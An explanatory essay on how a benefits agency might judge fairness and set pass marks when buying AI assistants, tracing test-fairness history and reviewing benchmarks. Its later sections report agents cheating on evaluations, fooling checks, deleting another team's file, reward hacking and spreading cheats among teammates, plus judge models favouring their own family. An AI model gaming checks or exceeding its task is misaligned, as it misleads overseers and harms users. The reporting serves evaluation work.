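A job-related test can predict performance well overall and still treat one group unfairly. In the 1960s, the psychologist T. Anne Cleary proposed checking for this by fitting one regression line (the straight line that best predicts later performance from test scores) to everyone's data. If the line consistently predicts too low or too high for a group, the test is biased for that group. When she compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions, she found little sign of bias against Black students. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they got. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts this history and shows that machine learning researchers later reinvented many of the same definitions of fairness.

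Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could satisfy Cleary's criterion and still shut out too many able people. He wanted each group's share of acceptances to match its share of the people who would succeed.

An invented example shows how the two definitions conflict. Suppose hundreds of assistants take an honesty test, and those from small vendors score one standard deviation lower on average than those from large developers. Within each group, scores correlate at 0.5 with how well the assistants later serve claimants. One line fits both groups:

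predicted performance = 0.5 × score

The score and performance scales both have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and zero is the large developers' average. An assistant passes if its score is at least 0 and succeeds if its performance is at least 0.

| | Large developers | Small vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | −1 |
| Average performance | 0 | −0.5 |
| Pass the test | 50% | 16% |
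| Would succeed in use | 50% | 31% |
| Passes for every assistant that would succeed | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Share of the assistants that would succeed that pass | 67% | 32% |

The test is fair by Cleary's definition, since a given score predicts the same performance whoever built the assistant, but it is unfair by Thorndike's. Of every hundred assistants from small vendors, 31 would succeed but only 16 would be accepted.

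The agency could meet Thorndike's criterion by lowering the small vendors' pass mark to −0.5, so that 31% of their assistants pass. But an assistant that barely passed at the lower mark would have a 39% chance of succeeding, compared with 50% at the ordinary mark, and claimants would bear the consequences of the additional failures.

Richard Darlington proved in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions can both hold only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups don't differ in performance. He restated each definition as the correlation that a fair test's scores should have with group membership. Suppose performance correlates at 0.2 with group membership and at 0.5 with test scores. Cleary's definition then requires a correlation of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 between group and score, and Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third definition, under which group membership has no effect on scores among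 candidates who perform equally well, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Thorndike's figure lies between the other two, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Under Cleary's definition, a test that predicts performance less well can show a larger gap between groups and still count as fair.

Research on such formulas had largely stopped by the end of the 1970s. Several of the people who had proposed them concluded that each formula contained a value judgement that its user could not settle with statistics. Hutchinson and Mitchell also point out that Cleary asked whether the test itself was fair, while Thorndike asked whether someone was using it fairly.

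### Adjusting the scores

In the early 1980s, the US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, tried to remove the gap in test scores between racial and ethnic groups. It converted each applicant's score on the General Aptitude Test Battery to a percentile within their own group and showed employers only the percentile. Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* gives an example from one family of skilled jobs, where a raw score of 300 became 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else.

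The Justice Department threatened to sue, and the two sides agreed to have a committee of scientists review the system. The committee's 1989 report includes the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, which illustrates the conflict with 136 employed carpenters. Supervisors had rated the carpenters, and the committee divided them at arbitrary cut-offs.

| | 91 white carpenters | 45 Black carpenters |
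|---|---|---|
| Passed the test, good at the job | 60 | 8 |
| Passed the test, poor at the job | 9 | 5 |
| Failed the test, good at the job | 11 | 8 |
| Failed the test, poor at the job | 11 | 24 |

The test seems to favour Black applicants, because 38% of the Black carpenters who passed were poor at the job, compared with 13% of the white carpenters who passed. It also seems to favour white applicants, because 50% of the Black carpenters who were good at the job failed the test, compared with 15% of the white carpenters who were good at it. Both calculations are correct, but the groups are small (the 50% is 8 people out of 16), and the figures assume that the supervisors' ratings were fair.

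The committee estimated that the battery's average correlation with job performance was only 0.30. With a predictor that weak, many able people fail, and more of them come from whichever group has lower average scores. The committee thought this was unfair to groups that already suffered from discrimination, and recommended keeping some form of adjustment.

Gottfredson objects that the committee presented a political preference as a scientific finding. She also argues that the remedy didn't fit the problem, because low scorers of every race suffer from these errors, but the adjustment raised the score of every Black and Hispanic applicant and nobody else's, and it most often helped high scorers. This seems a strong objection to the remedy, but it doesn't count against the committee's finding about able people who fail the test. Congress banned such adjustments in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

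Similar adjustments by a buyer, such as adding five points for small vendors or for languages in which every assistant does badly, wouldn't improve the assistants' answers. A test that predicts behaviour better would reduce the conflict for everyone.

### Choosing the questions

The other remedy changed the test itself. The Golden Rule Insurance Company and several Black applicants sued the Educational Testing Service (ETS) and an Illinois official over the exam for insurance agents. *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) describes the settlement that ended the case after eight years. ETS agreed to sort the questions into two groups and use the second only when it ran short of questions from the first. A question belonged in the first group if at least 40% of Black candidates, of white candidates and of all candidates answered it correctly, and if the shares of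 Black and white candidates who did so differed by less than 15 percentage points. ETS also had to publish results by race.

Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989) defend the arrangement in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*. They had helped bring it about as the company's expert and lawyers. They see no reason to use a question with a larger racial gap when another covers the same content and is equally hard. ETS's lawyer called it "an unwarranted inferential leap" to infer bias from a difference in performance.

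The lawyer was right about the inference. If one group has had worse training in annuities, a good question about annuities will show a large gap. Tests for differential item functioning avoid this mistake by comparing people of equal ability. *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) applied the settlement's rules to SAT questions and concluded that the rules were ineffective at finding biased questions and might make the test less reliable and valid. But *Test Construction Manipulating Score Differences Between Black and White Examinees* (1987), an ETS experiment, found that test designers could change the gap while keeping the same content and average difficulty, although this also affected reliability. It is therefore reasonable to ask how test designers use the freedom they have.

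The publication requirement has lasted better than the argument. The agreement was for seven years, but Pearson (2026) still published a "Golden Rule" report on how Illinois candidates did in 2025.

Suppose C's vendor asks the agency to drop its questions about foster children because A scores 30 points higher on them. Dropping them would bring the scores closer together but hide a difference that matters to foster families. The vendor would have a stronger objection if the questions required answers in a table, which A produces by default. The agency could then test the same rules with questions that any assistant can answer in ordinary sentences.

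### Where assistants differ from job applicants

Civil rights law protects people from exclusion on grounds such as race or sex, but vendors are not a protected class, and a vendor that loses one contract can bid for the next. The agency owes its bidders an honest competition, but it has no duty to accept assistants from each kind of company in proportion to how many would succeed, so Thorndike's definition matters little here. Cleary's still matters, because the agency needs a score of 85% to mean the same thing regardless of who built the assistant.

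Testers can also learn more about a model than about a person. Shapiro and colleagues point out that an employer can measure job performance only for the people it hired. The benefits agency can give a rejected assistant the same past enquiries as the winner to see whether the pass mark excluded a good assistant. It can also ask an assistant the same question in five languages, starting a new conversation each time so that no answer influences the next. The vendor can fix any fault the test reveals and resubmit the assistant in a month.

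The test's result affects claimants even though they don't take the test. They also have rights that vendors lack. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, for example, bars government agencies that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. If being generous to a vendor would give some claimants worse answers, the agency should put the claimants first.

### Judge models that favour their own family

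The agency plans to use one judge model for all three bidders, which removes some unfairness, but not if the judge prefers one bidder's style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written which. The researchers took each answer's average rank from the other seven judges and subtracted the rank its own model gave it. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and its own model ranked it third, the difference is +2.

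In the study by Ansari and colleagues, all eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Since every judge ranked the same answers, the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. The preference appeared with or without marking criteria. Revealing who had written each answer reduced it slightly, by about 0.09 places, so hiding vendors' names is not much of a safeguard. The preference was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. The judges were compared with one another, not with doctors, so these figures don't show whose ranking was right.

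A vendor's assistant and the judge may be different models from the same developer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Judges Matters*, using four older families of open models. Each judge compared two answers at a time, neither its own. A family's support is the average share of these comparisons that its answers won, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
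|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers gives a very different result. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.16 more support than it gave the others, while the Yi judge gave Yi's slightly less. This makes only Qwen look biased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. As in the Golden Rule case, a raw gap mixes real differences with bias. When Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and changed the judge, Qwen and Yi showed the same favouritism.

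The effect persisted after accounting for human readers' judgements, though the two readers agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Familiarity may be part of the cause, because judges could more easily predict text from their own model family. Changing which families sat on the panel altered 18.5% of the pairwise results. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the judge's verdict in 55.4% of cases, so a tester who compares answers in pairs should always run both orders.

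Only some judges have this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not, and one small Llama model marked its own answers down. The agency therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. It should ask each vendor which model its assistant runs on, then choose a judge from a family that no bidder uses. If that is impossible, it can use several judges and ignore each one's marks for its own family. A balanced panel that keeps those marks would cancel the favouritism only if every judge were equally biased, and in Awuni and colleagues' study the differences ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. In any case, caseworkers should mark the same number of answers from each bidder, because C leads B by less than a point on the truthfulness composite, and a slightly partial judge could easily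 produce that gap.

### A rival's rules and a rival's head start

A benchmark can also favour a vendor through its definition of bad behaviour. Several safety benchmarks take their forbidden categories from AI companies' usage policies. A developer that trained its model to follow one of those policies has an advantage over a developer that trained its model to follow different rules. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study of such benchmarks didn't test whether a developer's model scores better on a benchmark based on its own policy, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

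The question in *Griggs* is useful here. An assistant on a benefits website needs to refuse the requests that the agency wants it to refuse, but it doesn't need to follow another company's rules about dating advice or song lyrics. The agency should list those requests itself and remove any borrowed test question that doesn't match the list, before it knows which vendor would gain.

Unequal access to the questions is easier to document. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received about 20% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google about 19%, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. They also showed in a training experiment that this data can raise a model's results on a similar test. If such training improves test scores more than it improves behaviour in use, a system from a vendor that had the data will behave worse than another vendor's system with the same score. The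 test is then biased in Cleary's sense, which harms claimants as well as the other vendors. The agency can give all bidders the same sample questions on the same day and ask whether any of them has worked on an earlier version of the test.

### Scores that hold only in English

Applied to claimants, Cleary's idea is to ask whether a score of 90% for B predicts equally good answers for Spanish speakers and English speakers.

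The evidence on whether safety training works equally well across languages is mixed. *LSR* (2026) gave models matched harmful requests in English and four West African languages, including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo. Models refused about 90% of the English requests but only 35% to 55% of the others. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test, MultiJail, with 13 recent models and ten languages, and its results were much more reassuring. For all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap between widely used languages and those with little training data (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) was within one percentage point. The results of *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human markers, fall between the two. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, with the poorest results for jailbreaks and the best for protecting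 intellectual property.

These studies used different models, languages and requests, so they don't contradict one another. Developers may also have trained on MultiJail's requests, which had been public for years. A buyer can reasonably conclude that the gap has closed for some models in some languages, and that a result for Swahili may not hold for Hausa.

A refusal test covers only a small part of what claimants need. On voting questions before the 2026 midterms, AI services failed to answer more than twice as often in Spanish as in English. An average can hide a gap like that, as in these invented results for B:

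| Language | Share of enquiries | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 92% |
| Spanish | 15% | 84% |
| Somali | 5% | 58% |
| All | 100% | 89% |

The service is 89% accurate overall, but it gives Somali speakers a wrong answer 42% of the time. If the agency borrowed the four-fifths rule as a rough check, it would catch this gap, since the 58% accuracy for Somali speakers is only 63% of the 92% for English speakers. The agency would still miss the gap for Spanish speakers, who get wrong answers twice as often as English speakers but whose accuracy is 91% of the English rate. When a service is usually right, the agency should compare error rates.

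The test also needs enough questions in each language. If a test of 1,000 questions followed the mix of enquiries, only 50 would be in Somali, and the margin of error for the Somali score would be about 14 points. With 300 Somali questions, it would be under six.

A flawed test can lower an assistant's score in another language. If all three assistants fail a question in Somali that they pass in English, the translation may be wrong, but if only B fails it, the problem is more likely to be B. Marking needs a similar check. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, answers in Korean were on average half as long as those in English, and a judge biased toward long answers would mark them down unfairly. The study found the same pattern with a simpler form of marking, so length doesn't seem to explain its results. Caseworkers who speak the language should review both the questions and the marks.

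Claimants differ in more than language. Test questions tend to read as if a caseworker typed them at a desk. The agency could ask someone using a phone, someone who reads with difficulty and someone who relies on a screen reader to rewrite the same enquiry, and then report the system's results for each version.

### Political neutrality as a thing to measure

US purchasing rules also require ideological neutrality, which people define in incompatible ways. M-26-04 makes federal agencies write this requirement into their LLM contracts, and GSA's clause allows the government to test for "unsolicited ideological content".

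One common method, included in Vought's list of optional evidence, is to use matched prompts. A tester might ask for the best case for a cap on benefits, then the best case against it, and compare the answers for length, evidence, caveats and refusals. Another method is to give the model a political questionnaire and place it on a left-right spectrum. This provides weaker evidence because many models tend towards one end of an answer scale regardless of the statement. Both methods require someone to choose the topics, and in the first, a judge model with its own leanings may score the answers.

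Defenders of the requirement have a good argument. A government assistant answers people of every party, few of whom can see how the developer trained it, and a slant that no individual notices could still influence millions. Some critics of the rules also support testing for bias, and object mostly to the definition and to who has to meet it. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, told GSA that companies operating someone else's model cannot generally "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does. Making someone else responsible would not make neutrality easier to define.

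The difficulty resembles the one between Cleary and Thorndike. Suppose a tester collects 100 political claims from supporters of each of two parties, and 20 of one party's claims are false and 40 of the other's. An assistant that corrects every false claim and nothing else will correct one side twice as often. It is neutral if neutrality means treating equally false claims alike, but biased if it means correcting both sides at the same rate. To equalise the rates, it would have to let 20 false claims pass or "correct" 20 true ones, and either would violate the rules' other principle, truth-seeking. The tester could avoid the conflict in the test by choosing equally accurate claims from both sides, but then people would argue about who had checked the accuracy.

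Several kinds of evidence could support the claim that a neutrality score is valid. People from different parties, reading the answers without knowing which model wrote them, should mostly agree with the score. Models that researchers have trained to be partisan, in either direction, should score badly. The ranking of models should stay much the same when the judge or the topics change. An assistant shouldn't be able to get a high score just by refusing to discuss politics. Critics could look for the opposite results, such as readers from each party seeing bias against their own side in the same answer. If that happened often, the score would depend on who did the marking. Neither defenders nor critics of the score can produce this evidence if the government keeps the test secret.

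The benefits agency can test the system's political neutrality without settling what neutrality means in general. It can take 500 past enquiries and make two copies of each, adding a remark in favour of one party to the first copy and the same remark about the other party to the second. Entitlement to housing benefit doesn't depend on how someone votes, so the system's answers to the two copies should agree as often as its answers to the same question asked twice.

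## Setting the pass mark and making the decision

The benefits agency now has several uncertain scores for each assistant, and it must either sign a contract with a supplier or keep the telephone line as its only service. It makes a *false acceptance* if it puts on its website an assistant that will serve claimants badly, and a *false rejection* if it turns away one that would have served them well.

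### How common each error is

Suppose 10% of all the assistants on the market are unacceptable. A test flags 80% of those, and it also flags 15% of the acceptable ones. For 1,000 assistants:

| | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and rejected | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| Accepted | 20 | 765 | 785 |

Only about 2.5% of the accepted assistants are bad, compared with 10% if the agency had bought without a test. But about 63% of the rejected assistants are acceptable. A vendor whose assistant fails the test can truthfully say it is probably acceptable, but the agency can still be right to turn it down, because a 37% chance of a bad assistant is high.

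If the test catches only 30% of the bad assistants, 8.4% of the accepted ones are bad, which is little better than having no test. The agency still rejects 135 good ones.

Both results depend on the share of assistants that were bad to begin with. If half were bad, 19% of the assistants accepted under the first test would be bad, and only 16% of those rejected would be acceptable. The agency will seldom know the starting share, so it should calculate both results for several possible values.

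In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that do a similar sum for employers. An employer looks up the test's correlation with job performance, the share of applicants it will hire and the share who would do well anyway, and reads off how many of the people it hires will do well. Taylor and Russell thought psychologists were too gloomy about weak tests. A correlation of 0.30, which is about what the US Employment Service's aptitude battery achieved, accounts for only 9% of the variation in performance, but it gives these success rates:

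| Share who would do well anyway | Accept the top 10% | Accept the top 50% | Accept the top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 27% | 21% |
| 50% | 71% | 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 97% | 94% | 91% |

A weak test helps a buyer that rejects most candidates, especially when many of the candidates would fail in use, but it hardly helps a regulator that approves nine applications in ten. The benefits agency is choosing one of three assistants. On the same assumptions, the top scorer would have about a 60% chance of doing well, compared with 50% for an assistant chosen at random.

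The tables assume that scores and performance both follow a bell curve, and they count every failure as equally bad. They also require the correlation between scores and performance, and hardly anyone has measured how well scores on an honesty benchmark correlate with behaviour in use.

### Three ways to set a pass mark

William Angoff described the best-known method for setting a pass mark in 1971. Each judge imagines a barely acceptable candidate and estimates the chance that this candidate gets each question right. The estimates add up to the pass mark. If a caseworker acting as a judge gives four questions chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, the candidate is expected to get 3.2 right, which is a mark of 80%.

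Judges disagree about where to set the pass mark. Suppose five caseworkers set pass marks of 72%, 78%, 80%, 84% and 86% for admitting gaps in the rules. The average is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 73% to 87%, so another panel could easily have chosen a different number. B's score of 66% fails anywhere in that range, but C's 85% passes at 80% and would fail at 87%.

In 1993 a panel of the National Academy of Education called Angoff's method fundamentally flawed, because it asks judges for estimates that people are very bad at making. Defenders replied that training and a second round of judging help, and licensing boards still use the method widely. The problem is probably worse for AI, because caseworkers know what a barely competent trainee looks like, but language models can fail at things that people find easy. The agency could show its panel how some assistants outside the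 competition did on the same questions, then let the judges revise their estimates.

Another method is to compare the assistant with the present service. The agency could put its test questions to the telephone staff without telling them which callers are testers. If staff answer 80% of the settled questions correctly, that is a natural minimum for an assistant, though an imperfect one. A staff member who misremembers a rule misleads only their own callers, while an assistant with the same wrong rule can mislead everyone who asks about it. On the other hand, a test of the answers leaves out callers who hang up during the two-hour wait. Matching the present service is also a low standard if that service is poor.

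The third method compares the costs of the two errors. Let A be the cost of accepting a bad assistant and R the cost of rejecting a good one. Accepting has the lower expected cost if the chance that the assistant is bad is below

R / (R + A)

Suppose the officials think a false acceptance does 19 times as much harm as a false rejection. The agency should then accept an assistant only if the chance that it is bad is below 1/20, or 5%. Without a test, that chance is 10%, so the agency should buy nothing. An assistant that passes the stronger test has a 2.5% chance of being bad, so the agency should accept it. One that passes the weaker test still has an 8.4% chance, so that test can't change the decision and isn't worth paying for.

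The same reasoning applies to choosing between pass marks. The error counts below are invented, again for 1,000 assistants of which 100 are bad. The last three columns give the total cost when a false rejection costs 1.

| Pass mark | Bad ones accepted | Good ones rejected | False acceptance costs 2 | Costs 19 | Costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 45 | **145** | 995 | 2,045 |
| 80% | 20 | 135 | 175 | **515** | 935 |
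| 90% | 8 | 450 | 466 | 602 | **770** |

Any pass mark implies a ratio between the harm of approving a bad assistant and the harm of rejecting a good one. Officials may as well look at that ratio, although they will object that nobody can put a price on a family's lost rent. The ratio also depends on who else is bidding. Rejecting a good assistant does little harm when another good one is available, and much more when it leaves claimants in the queue for another year.

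This also explains why an agency might accept an assistant with conditions. If staff check every answer about money before the claimant sees it, a bad assistant does less damage. If that lowers the loss caused by a false acceptance from 19 to 4, the limit rises from 5% to 20%, and the agency can reasonably accept an assistant it would otherwise have to reject.

### Separate minimums or an average

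The agency has three truthfulness scores for each assistant. It can set a minimum for each score, or set one pass mark for the average, which lets a high score make up for a low one.

| | Correctness | Admitting gaps | Steadiness | Average | Average of at least 80%? | At least 80% on each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 48% | 79% | 73.7% | no | no |
| B | 88% | 66% | 96% | 83.3% | yes | no |
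| C | 83% | 85% | 84% | 84.0% | yes | yes |

B passes on average even though it invents a rule for a third of the questions that have no settled answer. Its excellent steadiness doesn't help a claimant who gets an invented rule, and may even hurt, since B will stick to its answer. Separate minimums make sense for failures like this, which good scores elsewhere can't make up for.

Separate minimums for each test also cause more false rejections. An assistant whose true rate is 82% on every test has about an 11% chance of scoring below an 80% minimum on 500 questions. With three such minimums, it has about a 30% chance of failing at least one, and with ten, nearly 70%. An agency that keeps adding minimums to be careful will end up rejecting almost every system, mostly at random. It should set a few minimums for the failures it fears most and use an average for the rest.

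### What a run of clean cases is worth

Some failures, such as giving out an ex-partner's address, are so serious that the agency wants to see none. Suppose C handles 400 privacy cases without a disclosure. If the true failure rate were 0.75%, the chance of 400 clean cases would be 0.9925^400, or about 5%. So the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.75%, which would still allow up to 7,500 disclosures in a million uses.

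Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of the bound. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this rule to doctors in 1983 because reports of new treatments often emphasized that a few dozen patients had had no complications. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the agency would need about 300,000 cases without a failure, which is more than any tester will read.

The bound holds only if the 400 cases are a random sample of the kind of conversations that claimants will have. If caseworkers made up the cases, it applies to the kind of conversations caseworkers imagine. The bound also assumes that the marker notices every disclosure. If the marker catches only half, the bound doubles to 1.5%. For rare and serious failures, it is usually better to remove the opportunity, for example by giving the assistant no access to addresses so that it can't disclose one from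 the files.

### Why the top scorer tends to disappoint

A buyer who picks the highest-scoring of several bidders has the same problem as one who sees only the best of a vendor's many versions, because the top score is probably due partly to luck. James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) called this the *optimizer's curse*. With 500 questions and a score of about 85%, the standard error is 1.6 points. If three bidders are equally good, the winner's score will be about 1.4 points too high on average, and with ten bidders about 2.5. A bidder tested on only 100 questions has a standard error of 3.6 points and is more likely to win by luck, so all bidders should answer the same number of questions.

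A buyer can correct for this by pulling each score towards the average:

best estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)

The vendors' own honesty scores were 91%, 86% and 79%, with an average of 85.3%. If their reliability is 0.30, the invented figure for one benchmark in one set-up, the best estimates pull each score towards the average, giving 87.0% for A, 85.5% for B and 83.4% for C. The order stays the same, but the gap between A and C shrinks from 12 points to less than four, and C would clear the 80% mark that its raw score missed. An average of three bidders is too rough to justify the decimals, but the estimates do show that the case for rejecting C at 79% was weak.

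### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Many buyers will soon be looking at the cheating rates on *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Agents carry out ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private. An agent cheats if it fools the check instead of doing the job, or if it gets the job done by doing something it shouldn't. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was using. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

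GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate among 20 models, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A vendor might put these figures in a bid.

| Claim in the bid | Support from the rates |
|---|---|
| "In these scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheats far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash" | Strong. The gap is 62 points |
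| "Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon" | Weak. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Neon's rate is uncertain too |
| "GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat in about 0.8% of your tasks" | None without evidence that the agency's tasks resemble the scenarios |
| "GPT-6.2 Astra is honest with the public" | Very little. Gray Swan measures sycophancy and manipulative design separately |
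| "The model with the lowest cheating rate is the safest" | None. Google's newest models did better than most at resisting instructions hidden in documents |

A model that never cheated in the 25 scenarios might still cheat in up to 11% of office tasks, even if the scenarios were a random sample of those tasks. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so they aren't a random sample. Astra also has the lowest of 20 rates, so its next result will probably be a little worse, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

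Other tests show how much a cheating rate can vary. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a report covering early 2026 in which the evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one set of coding tasks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and found cheating in 37.1% of all passes, although an earlier NIST audit had found it in 0.3% of that benchmark's logs. The two figures have different denominators, but that can't explain much of the gap. A stern warning in the instructions cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but increased it in four of the models. A vendor's standing instructions could therefore raise or lower the rate.

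How often an agent cheats can also depend on the other agents around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A cheating rate measured on single agents may therefore be no guide to the rate in a product where several agents share their work.

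*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) also warns that human inspectors and judge models can both be unreliable at detecting cheating. It plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can tell when an agent uses one. NIST describes its figures as what its tool detected rather than an absolute claim about any model. The UK AI Security Institute treats its rates as lower bounds for the same reason (*Frontier AI Trends Report*).

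Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, takes the results as a warning about higher-stakes work. Anthropic research that Faisal mentions gives this some support, because models that learned to cheat during training went on to worse misbehaviour. But that is evidence about what training can do to a model, and it doesn't show that commercial models would rank the same on large cheats as on small ones.

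The weight an agency should give the rates depends on what it is buying. They are nearly irrelevant for an assistant that only answers questions. An assistant that also works through a backlog of enquiries could cheat by closing them unanswered, so a rate of 62.8% for the underlying model is a good reason to demand tests for that behaviour before going further. Buyers should also know that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it funds its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

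### A pilot and outside assessors

A pilot gives the agency evidence from its own claimants. C could draft replies to 1,000 real enquiries while staff check each one before it goes out. Suppose staff find an invented rule in 20 replies, and six of those would have made the claimant lose a payment or miss a deadline. The serious error rate is then 0.6%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 1.3%. Suppose staff also check 1,000 recorded telephone calls in the same way and find nine serious errors. These results wouldn't show that C is better than the telephone line, but they would make it unlikely that C is much worse.

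People who check a machine's work get bored and start to approve answers without checking them properly. The agency can measure this by mixing 50 wrong answers into the ones staff review. If staff catch 40, they are missing about one error in five, and C's serious error rate is closer to 0.75%.

The agency can't look inside the company that built the model, but some outsiders now can. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, was getting access much like an employee's and would publish its findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess.

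METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early result of this arrangement, gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to disclose that and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore get an expert judgment that is worth more than the developer's own word, but they can't check most of the evidence behind it. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the arrangement will produce meaningful oversight. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that access has to come with expertise and repeatable tests.

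These assessments also don't help the agency decide whether C knows the housing rules. METR's October assessment was about how much AI speeds up AI research, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged whole companies rather than single models. The agency could still copy the arrangement on a small scale by choosing an assessor, giving them access to the vendor's logs, standing instructions and version history, and requiring them to report whatever the vendor blacked out.

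### Contract terms, monitoring and retesting

A good decision can go bad after signing, so the contract has to let the agency act on what it learns later, and many contracts don't. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It found that 77% of their provisions were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. Some of the contracts run for a decade or more. The report recommends standard clauses, closer review for riskier systems, and a vendor fact sheet at every award and renewal.

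It also describes cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it without a new competition. This saves money, but an agency that adopts the contract also takes on a pass mark that someone else chose for different claimants. It should at least rerun the test on its own enquiries.

GSA's clause lets a federal agency suspend use. The benefits agency would also want the right to go back to the previous version, access to conversation records, and payment that depends on the assistant passing the same tests at renewal.

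Monitoring works best when the agency sets an alarm threshold in advance. Suppose staff mark 400 random conversations a month. If C invents a rule in 2% of them, as in the pilot, they will find about eight. With a threshold of 14, a false alarm will occur in about 3% of months. If the rate doubles, the alarm has about a 73% chance of going off in the first month and a 93% chance of going off within two months. Random samples of this size will miss rare disasters, so staff should also read conversations flagged by a filter or a complaint, and leave those out of the monthly rate.

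The agency should retest each new model version, because an update can make the model's behavior better or worse. On Gray Swan's tracker, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. An OpenAI update, however, made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The agency should also retest when the vendor changes the search tool or the standing instructions, and when benefit rates change.

### What a score adds to what the buyer knows

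Testing costs money, and some of it will add little to what the agency already knows. *Incremental validity* is how much a score improves a prediction the agency could already make from other evidence. The psychologist Lee Sechrest argued in 1963 that a test should be shown to have incremental validity before anyone uses it, because a test can predict well and still be redundant.

For two predictors, the combined correlation R with the outcome is given by

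R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are each predictor's correlation with the outcome, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose the agency's own trial on past enquiries correlates at 0.60 with behaviour in use. The vendor's honesty score correlates at 0.40 with behaviour and at 0.50 with the trial. Together they reach 0.61, so the honesty score adds almost nothing. A privacy test that correlates at only 0.30 with behaviour, but is unrelated to the trial, would raise the figure to 0.67. The weaker test is the better purchase.

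Gray Swan's rates are partly redundant in this sense. The seven lowest all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so an official who knows a model's developer can already guess some of the result. But the official could not have guessed the ten-point difference between two versions of Claude Opus from the developer's name.

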